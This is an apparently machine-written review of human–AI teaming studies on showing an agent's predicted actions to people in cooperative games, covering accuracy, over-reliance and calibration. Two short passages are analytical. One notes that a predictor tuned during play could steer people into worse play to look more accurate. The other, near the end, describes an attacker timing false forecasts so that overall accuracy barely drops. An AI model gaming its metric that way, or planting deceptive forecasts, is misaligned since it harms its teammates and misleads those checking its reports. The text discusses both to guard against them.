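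Thirty people played with the coach and thirty without. Teams with the coach scored 90.8 in the first game, compared with 78.6 without it, which means they finished about 12 steps sooner after allowing for interruptions. In the second game, they rescued 6.1 victims, compared with 5.3. The coach interrupted about four times per trial in the first game and twice in the second. The researchers report p-values below .001 and .01. With 30 people per group, values this low seem to require counting each person's three trials separately, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than reported.

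Most people found the coach helpful, although one complained that a suggestion had come too late. Their opinion of the robot did not change.

This gain is the clearest in these studies, but we can't attribute it to knowledge of the partner's intentions alone. The coach also knew where everything was, gave the player time to think, and told the player what to do. A simple map of the hidden area might have provided some of the same benefit.

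### Why do the results differ?

| Study | People | What they saw or heard | Performance | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 87 in three groups | Arrows for the agent's next three actions, at 5 steps per second | Higher in four of five kitchens | Better sense of the agent's intentions, no change in satisfaction with it |
| Le Guillou and colleagues | 60 in two groups | The agent's own goals and next movement, at 10 steps per second | No significant difference | More trust |
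| Fernandes and Sardinha | 38 in three groups | The agent's current subtask as text or speech, at 10 steps per second | No significant difference | Weaker bond with speech |
| Paleja and colleagues | 30, each with all three displays | A short phrase or a decision tree while building a house | Novices faster with the phrase, experts slower with explanations | Higher ratings with the tree |
| *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* | 50 in five groups | A decision tree between rounds | No gain from seeing it, some from editing it | Higher ratings when people could edit it |
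| *Socratic* | 60 in two groups | A recommended plan during a pause | Higher in both tasks | Most found the coach useful |

Small samples explain only part of the disagreement between these experiments. In Fernandes and Sardinha's experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the messages runs from 25 points lower to about 4 points higher, so the data are compatible with a gain of at most a fifth of a soup. A similar calculation for Le Guillou and colleagues' experiment gives an upper limit of about 0.3 standard deviations. With 29 people in each of Wang and colleagues' groups, a difference in one kitchen with one agent has to be at least about 0.5 standard deviations to reach significance. Small experiments that report significant effects tend to overestimate them, so the true effect of the arrows may be smaller than reported. But the other two experiments do not seem to show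 a smaller version of the same benefit, because the informed groups scored slightly lower in both.

The speed of the game fits the pattern better. To give people more time, Wang and colleagues ran theirs at five steps per second, half the speed of the two experiments that found no gain. At the higher speed, three arrows would cover only 0.3 seconds, hardly enough time to notice them and press a key. People also had more time when the coach stopped the game and when they built the house, which took minutes. But speed can't explain why experts built more slowly with explanations, or why studying decision trees between rounds had no effect.

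Wang and colleagues' experiment supports the idea that displaying an AI partner's intentions helps only when players need to coordinate. The same people saw the same kind of arrows at the same speed in every kitchen, and the arrows failed only in Clear Division, where the players' routes hardly cross. Le Guillou and colleagues' finding that people did better by acting alone is also consistent with this idea. However, everyone played the kitchens in the same order, with Clear Division last. By then, each person had played eight games with the two agents and may have learned their habits well enough to do without arrows. A need for coordination may be necessary for a display to help, but it isn't sufficient. Fernandes and Sardinha chose Counter Circuit because its players get in each other's way, and their messages still didn't help.

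The form of the display could explain the failure in Counter Circuit. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* distinguishes between the subtasks players have to coordinate, so that two people don't both fetch a dish for one soup, and the movements they have to coordinate, so that they don't collide. The statement "I'm going to pick up an onion" helps with subtasks but doesn't show which side of the counter the agent will take. Arrows show this directly, in the part of the screen where people are already looking. However, Le Guillou and colleagues' display included the agent's next movement and did not raise scores, so showing movements doesn't always work either.

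Players' skill may also affect whether seeing an AI partner's intentions helps. Fernandes and Sardinha's participants rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and the researchers compare their result with that of the slower experts in Minecraft. Wang and colleagues recruited mostly over the internet and say that their results depend heavily on how well people play. If their participants were less experienced, they had more to learn from the arrows. But even a very good player who doesn't know a particular agent can't guess which way it will go around an obstacle.

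The remaining difference is that one study used a forecast and the other a stated intention. Wang and colleagues' predictor learned from what the agent went on to do, while Fernandes and Sardinha's agent announced a choice that it might reverse a tenth of a second later. A written message stayed on the screen for four seconds, during which the manager made about 40 new choices, so the announcements were probably less useful for planning. Statements of intention can still work if the agent sticks to them. The short phrases helped novices in Minecraft, where the robot followed simple fixed rules for long stretches of the task.

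The messages seem most likely to have failed in Counter Circuit because of speed and the agent's frequent changes of plan. Le Guillou and colleagues' result is better explained by the limited benefit of coordinating with their agent, because their own data support that explanation. Both explanations are judgements about experiments that differ in several ways, and a direct test could overturn them.

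### Comparisons that no study has isolated

None of these experiments varied the speed of the game while keeping everything else the same. None showed people both a forecast and a stated intention from the same agent, or compared arrows with a highlighted subtask in the same part of the screen. None defined groups of beginners and experienced players in advance and then randomly assigned the players in each group to play with or without predictions.

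One experiment could settle two of these questions. Fernandes and Sardinha's agent can report its current subtask, and a predictor trained on recordings of its play could forecast which subtask it will complete. Researchers could split participants into four groups, showing each group either the report or the forecast with the same icon, and running the game at either five or ten steps per second. They would need about 64 people per group, or 256 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two groups. They would also need a fifth group, shown no icon, to find out whether either kind of message helps.

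Wang and colleagues' random arrows were a valuable control that the other experiments with live displays lacked. But random arrows point in senseless directions, and people can soon learn to ignore them. A more demanding control would show arrows that continue the agent's last movement, which would look reasonable and often be right. The trained predictor would have to outperform these arrows to justify the half a million steps of recordings used to train it.

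Researchers could repeat the experiment with the kitchens in a random order to separate the effect of needing to coordinate from the effect of practice. They could also measure cooperation more directly than by counting soups. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), a study of how far human and AI players depend on each other in Overcooked, asks people separately whether they tried to work with their partner and whether the partner responded. If a display makes people try harder to coordinate with an agent that doesn't respond, researchers could see this by comparing the two answers, even when the score stays the same.

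## How accurate must predictions be before people act on them?

The arrows raised scores in four kitchens even though they were often wrong. Wang and colleagues measured how often their predictor got a single action right in recorded games with artificial partners it had not trained with, and then in the games with people. The table gives the percentages.

| Kitchen | Self-play agent, artificial partners | Self-play agent, people | Fictitious co-play agent, artificial partners | Fictitious co-play agent, people |
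|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 79.4 | 82.3 | 89.5 | 86.6 |
| Double Rings | 70.9 | 61.8 | 87.6 | 78.3 |
| Double Counters | 73.7 | 65.8 | 85.4 | 76.5 |
| Matrix | 76.1 | 60.4 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Clear Division | 73.4 | 77.9 | 91.4 | 83.1 |

With human partners, accuracy ranged from 60% to 87%. Wang and colleagues write that this was lower than with artificial partners in 8 of the 10 cases, but their table shows only 7. The error makes little difference, because average accuracy still fell by about five percentage points for the self-play agent and six for the other.

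Unfamiliar situations created by people probably explain much of the drop, but Wang and colleagues also mention that the agent's next moves depend on what its partner does in the meantime, which limits accuracy no matter how much data the predictor has. Suppose the agent walks straight on unless someone steps in its way, and a person does so 20% of the time without warning. Even a perfect predictor would then be right about that move only 80% of the time. In half of the recorded games, the artificial partner acted deterministically, so the predictor could learn to anticipate the partner too.

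Higher accuracy did not bring larger benefits. Scores rose in Matrix, where the self-play agent's arrows were right 60% of the time, but not in Clear Division, where they were right 78% of the time. Wang and colleagues say that the improvement depends heavily on accuracy, but they compared the trained arrows only with random ones, so we can't determine from their experiment how accurate arrows have to be.

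### Three arrows make one route

Someone who wants to know where the agent is going may need all three arrows to be right. If each arrow is right 62% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right in about 24% of forecasts (0.62³). At 87% per arrow, all three are right in about 65%. Wang and colleagues report no accuracy for whole sequences, whereas Chung and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if all five actions were correct.

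The accuracy per action, a, sets only loose limits on the share of forecasts that are right throughout:

1 − 3(1 − a) ≤ P(all three right) ≤ a

At 87% accuracy per arrow, the share of forecasts with every arrow correct lies between about 60% and 87%. At 62%, it could be anywhere from zero to 62%. The share will be near the top of its range if errors cluster, as when the agent heads for a different pot and every arrow is wrong at once, and near the bottom if the model blends several routes into one that the agent never takes.

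People may not need an exact match, though. Parekh, Bramblett and Bezzo (2024), in *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, cite research suggesting that people predict the general kind of behaviour, such as whether a car will merge or stay in its lane. For someone deciding which side of an obstacle to take, the best measure would be how often the arrows show the correct side.

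### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Accuracy on recorded games also leaves out how people react to the arrows, which can change what the agent does. Economists have worried about this kind of feedback since 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast would invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the general problem with a response function R, which gives the outcome y that follows when people see the forecast ŷ:

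y = R(ŷ)

A public forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ).

Take the robot and the person at the obstacle. A screen shows the probability q that the robot will take the upper route, and the person takes the lower route with probability q. Suppose the robot goes above 90% of the time when the person goes below, and 30% of the time when the person also goes above. Then

R(q) = 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q

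Without a screen, the person chooses either route equally often and the robot goes above 60% of the time. A predictor trained on those games shows the person a 60% chance that the robot will go above. The person now goes below more often, so the robot goes above 66% of the time. If the developer retrains the predictor on the new games, it shows 66%, and the robot's share rises to about 70%. With further retraining, the prediction and the robot's share converge at 75%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give conditions under which repeated retraining settles. The main condition is that changes in the model must not change the data too much.

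In some cases, no arrow can be correct because the person's reaction to it changes what the agent does. For example, two pots might each need one more onion, and a helpful person standing near both might fill whichever pot the arrows point to. The agent then turns to the other pot, so the arrows are always wrong. A forecast of 50% for each pot could match what happens, but it would give the person no information about which pot the agent will choose.

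*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves a general version of both parts of this example. A predictor can always find calibrated forecasts, meaning that events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, even when the forecasts influence the events. But such forecasts can explain none of the variation in what happens. The proof assumes that a forecast affects only the outcome, not the information that the predictor starts from. In a kitchen this assumption fails after one step, because the person's reaction to one set of arrows becomes part of the input for the next.

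One remedy is to train on games in which people can see the arrows. Another is to make each forecast conditional on what the other agent does. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024) describes a model that forecasts a person's movements separately for each plan the robot might follow. A display could do the reverse and show the person where the robot will go if they take the upper route and where it will go if they take the lower one.

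A predictor retrained on live games might become more accurate by making the team play worse. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits the world as it is, from steering, which changes the world to make it easier to predict. For example, if the arrows made a nervous player stand still, the agent might repeat one simple loop, which would raise accuracy while the team served less soup. Wang and colleagues' predictor could not learn to do this because it trained only on finished recordings, but a developer who tuned a predictor for accuracy during play would also need to watch the score.

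### What a wrong belief costs

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, argue that the accuracy needed before acting depends on how bad a wrong action would be, so no single level is enough in every situation. They studied coordinators, which are programs that assign tasks or give hints based on what they infer about their teammates, rather than people reading a display. But their basic calculation applies to anyone deciding whether to act on an uncertain belief.

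Suppose acting on a right belief gains 1 unit compared with ignoring it, and acting on a wrong belief loses L units. If the belief is right with probability a, the expected gain is

a − (1 − a) · L

This is zero when

a = L / (1 + L)

Suppose a cook saves two steps by following a correct arrow. If following a wrong arrow wastes two steps, the loss equals the gain, so L is 1 and the break-even accuracy is 50%. If it wastes six steps, the loss is three times the gain, so L is 3 and the break-even accuracy is 75%.

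By the same formula, a prediction with accuracy a is worth acting on as long as L is below a / (1 − a). At 60% accuracy, this holds if following a wrong arrow loses less than 1.5 times what following a right one gains. At 87%, the limit is about 6.5 times. A person who needs the whole route and gets it right only 24% of the time should follow it only if a wrong route loses less than a third of what a right one gains.

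Overall accuracy can still mislead, because a forecast is useful only when it changes what the person does. Suppose that in 80 out of 100 situations the arrows match what the person already expected, and are right in 72 of them. In the other 20 they differ from what the person expected, and are right in 8. The arrows are 80% accurate overall but only 40% accurate in the situations where they could change what the person does, which is too low even at L = 1.

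Beaumaster and Schrater found that the break-even accuracy was higher when mistakes did more harm in simulations too. In one task, a coordinator assigned jobs to twelve workers with hidden preferences, who would otherwise have chosen reasonable jobs for themselves. The coordinator needed 66% accuracy to do better than leaving them alone when a bad assignment only wasted a round, and 78% when it also put the worker out of action for several rounds. In their version of Hanabi, each player privately followed one of two conventions for reading hints, so the others had to infer which. A team that lost all its lives scored zero, and the break-even accuracy was 62% with five lives and 85% with one.

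### Mistakes that come together

The simple formula covers one belief at a time. When a team depends on several beliefs, it also matters whether they tend to be wrong at the same time. The table shows how often the team fails in Beaumaster and Schrater's example of two beliefs, each right 80% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Errors always shared |
|---|---|---|
| The team fails only if both beliefs are wrong | 4% | 20% |
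| The team fails if either belief is wrong | 36% | 20% |

In the first row, one correct belief can make up for a wrong one, so shared errors do harm because no correct belief is left to compensate. In the second, any mistake causes failure, so two mistakes do less damage on the same occasion than on separate ones. Accuracy is 80% throughout, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

The same reasoning applies to arrows. The second row covers a person who needs a whole route. At 62% accuracy per action, all three arrows would be right 62% of the time if their errors were fully shared, compared with 24% if the errors were independent. The first row covers two people who could each prevent a collision but rely on the same screen, so one wrong forecast misleads them both.

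Hanabi resembled the first row when teams had two or more lives, because several players can save an important card if at least one of them understands the teammate who holds it. In games with five lives, Beaumaster and Schrater gave players beliefs that were right 65% of the time. They scored teams on a scale where 0 means playing without such beliefs and 1 means playing with true ones. Teams whose players made independent errors scored 0.09, and teams whose players all made the same errors scored −0.24.

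Copies of the same language model often made the same errors. When a teammate's behaviour gave some evidence of its convention, GPT-5.4-mini misread the convention 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 misread it 11% of the time. But the chance that three copies of the same model all misread such a teammate fell only from 16% with GPT-5.4-mini to 9% with Claude Opus 5.5. If the copies' errors had been independent, those figures would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. A rule based only on accuracy approved five language-model teams that did worse than teams with no beliefs about conventions.

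In the job-assignment task, the accuracy rule was too strict. Seven trained classifiers were right 42–53% of the time, well below the break-even point for independent errors. Yet acting on their predictions beat doing nothing in 33 of 35 combinations of classifier and penalty, mainly because fewer than 0.4% of their errors carried a high penalty.

Beaumaster and Schrater therefore propose a test, the Blind-Spot Gate, that estimates the benefit of a whole deployment:

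benefit = b₀ + Σ q(u) · c(u) + Σ q(u, v) · I(u, v)

Here b₀ is the benefit when every belief is right, q(u) is how often belief u is wrong, and c(u) is the effect of that error alone. For each pair of beliefs, q(u, v) is how often both are wrong, and I(u, v) is the extra effect when they are wrong together. The researchers measure the effects by replaying simulated games with deliberate errors, and approve the deployment if the total is above zero.

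The test was tried on 57 combinations of language-model team and cost, using 20 random splits of the data. The accuracy rule approved an average of 3.2 clearly harmful deployments per split. The gate approved none, but it also rejected more of the beneficial deployments than the accuracy rule did. With the seven classifiers, the gate approved about 19 of 21 combinations, while the accuracy rule rejected them all.

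The theory did not predict every result. Of 73 predictions the researchers registered in advance, 48 held, 3 held in part, 21 failed and one went unscored. For instance, they expected shared errors to help in Hanabi with one life, but two opposing effects cancelled each other out. They also predicted that the gate would never approve a clearly harmful use of a Bayesian model, but it did so in one of 20 divisions. To use the gate for arrows, a developer would also need simulated people who react to wrong arrows as real people do.

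### Following a wrong arrow

People can rely on a display far more than its accuracy justifies. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 people wearing an augmented-reality headset searched a room of 48 objects. For half of them, the headset's cue picked out the wrong object on 17% of trials, and the instructions warned that it might not be reliable. People answered correctly about 65% of the time without any cue, 89% when an arrow pointed to the right object, and 13% when it pointed to a lookalike, although they could have reported that the object was missing.

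A picture of the object led to fewer such mistakes, probably because people had to compare it with what they saw. Accuracy fell from 80% to 43% when the cue was wrong. But people were slower with the picture than with no cue. The figures for wrong cues come from only about two trials per person for each kind of cue, so the percentages are uncertain, but the gap between arrow and picture is very large.

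A correct arrow added 24 percentage points to accuracy and a wrong one took away 52, so L is about 2.2 and the arrow must be right roughly 68% of the time to break even. This assumes that people would trust a less accurate arrow just as much. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an earlier review of 20 studies by Wickens and Dixon, which found that automated aids did more harm than good below a reliability of about 70%. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, since the break-even point depends on the task. Three of Wang and colleagues' figures for people are below 70%, yet their arrows helped in those kitchens. A wrong arrow in Overcooked may set a person back only a step or two, and the next arrow appears a fifth of a second later.

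People adjust how much they rely on automation as they experience it, but the adjustment can lag. In Schuler's review of earlier experiments, people followed alarms more often when more of the alarms were true, and checked for themselves more often when the automation was poor. Schuler also describes an experiment in which an aid's reliability switched between 55% and 95%. People who began with the good aid sharply reduced their reliance when it got worse, while those who began with the poor one were slow to rely on it more after it improved. Wang and colleagues' players started in Coordination Ring, where the self-play agent's arrows were right 82% of the time, and three kitchens later reached Matrix, where the arrows were right 60% of the time. Their early experience could have led them to trust the arrows too much in Matrix.

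Losing people's trust is also harmful, because they then ignore good advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people with low trust in an AI rejected correct advice more often, and that misplaced reliance was more common when trust was either very low or very high. Trust can fall even when the agent doesn't show people a prediction. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, a robot that misjudged its partner's attitude to risk earned less for the team, and people trusted it less over time.

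### Showing doubt, or showing nothing

Showing people how sure the predictor is might help, but the results are mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing an AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong, although they still tended to follow wrong advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted confident advice more readily but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. It also cites evidence that people respond more to the accuracy they observe than to the confidence an AI states. Hedged wording made people accept less advice overall without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

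Showing a predictor's uncertainty may be more useful in a cooking game than in these studies of advice. A player who learns that the agent could take either of two routes doesn't have to guess better than the predictor, because waiting a step or avoiding both routes often loses little time. The displayed probabilities must match how often the agent takes each route, however, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that modern neural networks are often wrong when they are confident. A developer would have to check the probabilities in games with people, since a predictor trained only on games with artificial partners may be overconfident when the agent plays with anyone else.

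The predictor could also withhold doubtful forecasts. Suppose half of its forecasts are right 90% of the time and the other half 40%, and that acting on a right forecast gains 1 unit while acting on a wrong one loses 3. Showing every forecast loses an average of 0.4 units per situation. Showing only the more accurate half gains 0.3, because the withheld forecasts would have lost more than they gained. Beaumaster and Schrater found a similar benefit in Hanabi when players held back risky hints until they had evidence of a teammate's convention. After one round of watching, this raised the team's result to 0.30, compared with −0.18 or worse when players acted on every belief.

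### A predictor that someone has tampered with

Neither remedy protects people from a manipulated predictor, because whoever controls the arrows also controls the displayed confidence. Wang and colleagues raised this danger but did not test such a predictor. An attacker can time false forecasts for dangerous moments, whereas ordinary errors also fall on harmless ones. In a 400-step game, false forecasts at four steps would lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point, far less than the normal difference between kitchens.

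People may not notice when a predictor is very bad. Players who didn't know that the arrows they saw were random still tended to rate their satisfaction with the predictor at 3 or 4 out of 7. Wang and colleagues suggest that players gave middling scores because they had nothing to compare the predictor with.

An automatic log that compares each forecast with the agent's next moves would be a better guard than the players' impressions, but it reveals a false forecast only after someone may have acted on it. A second predictor on a separate computer could give a warning sooner, whenever the two disagree, and an attacker would have to alter both. If both were trained on the same data, though, they would probably share many unintentional errors, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the arrows were right.
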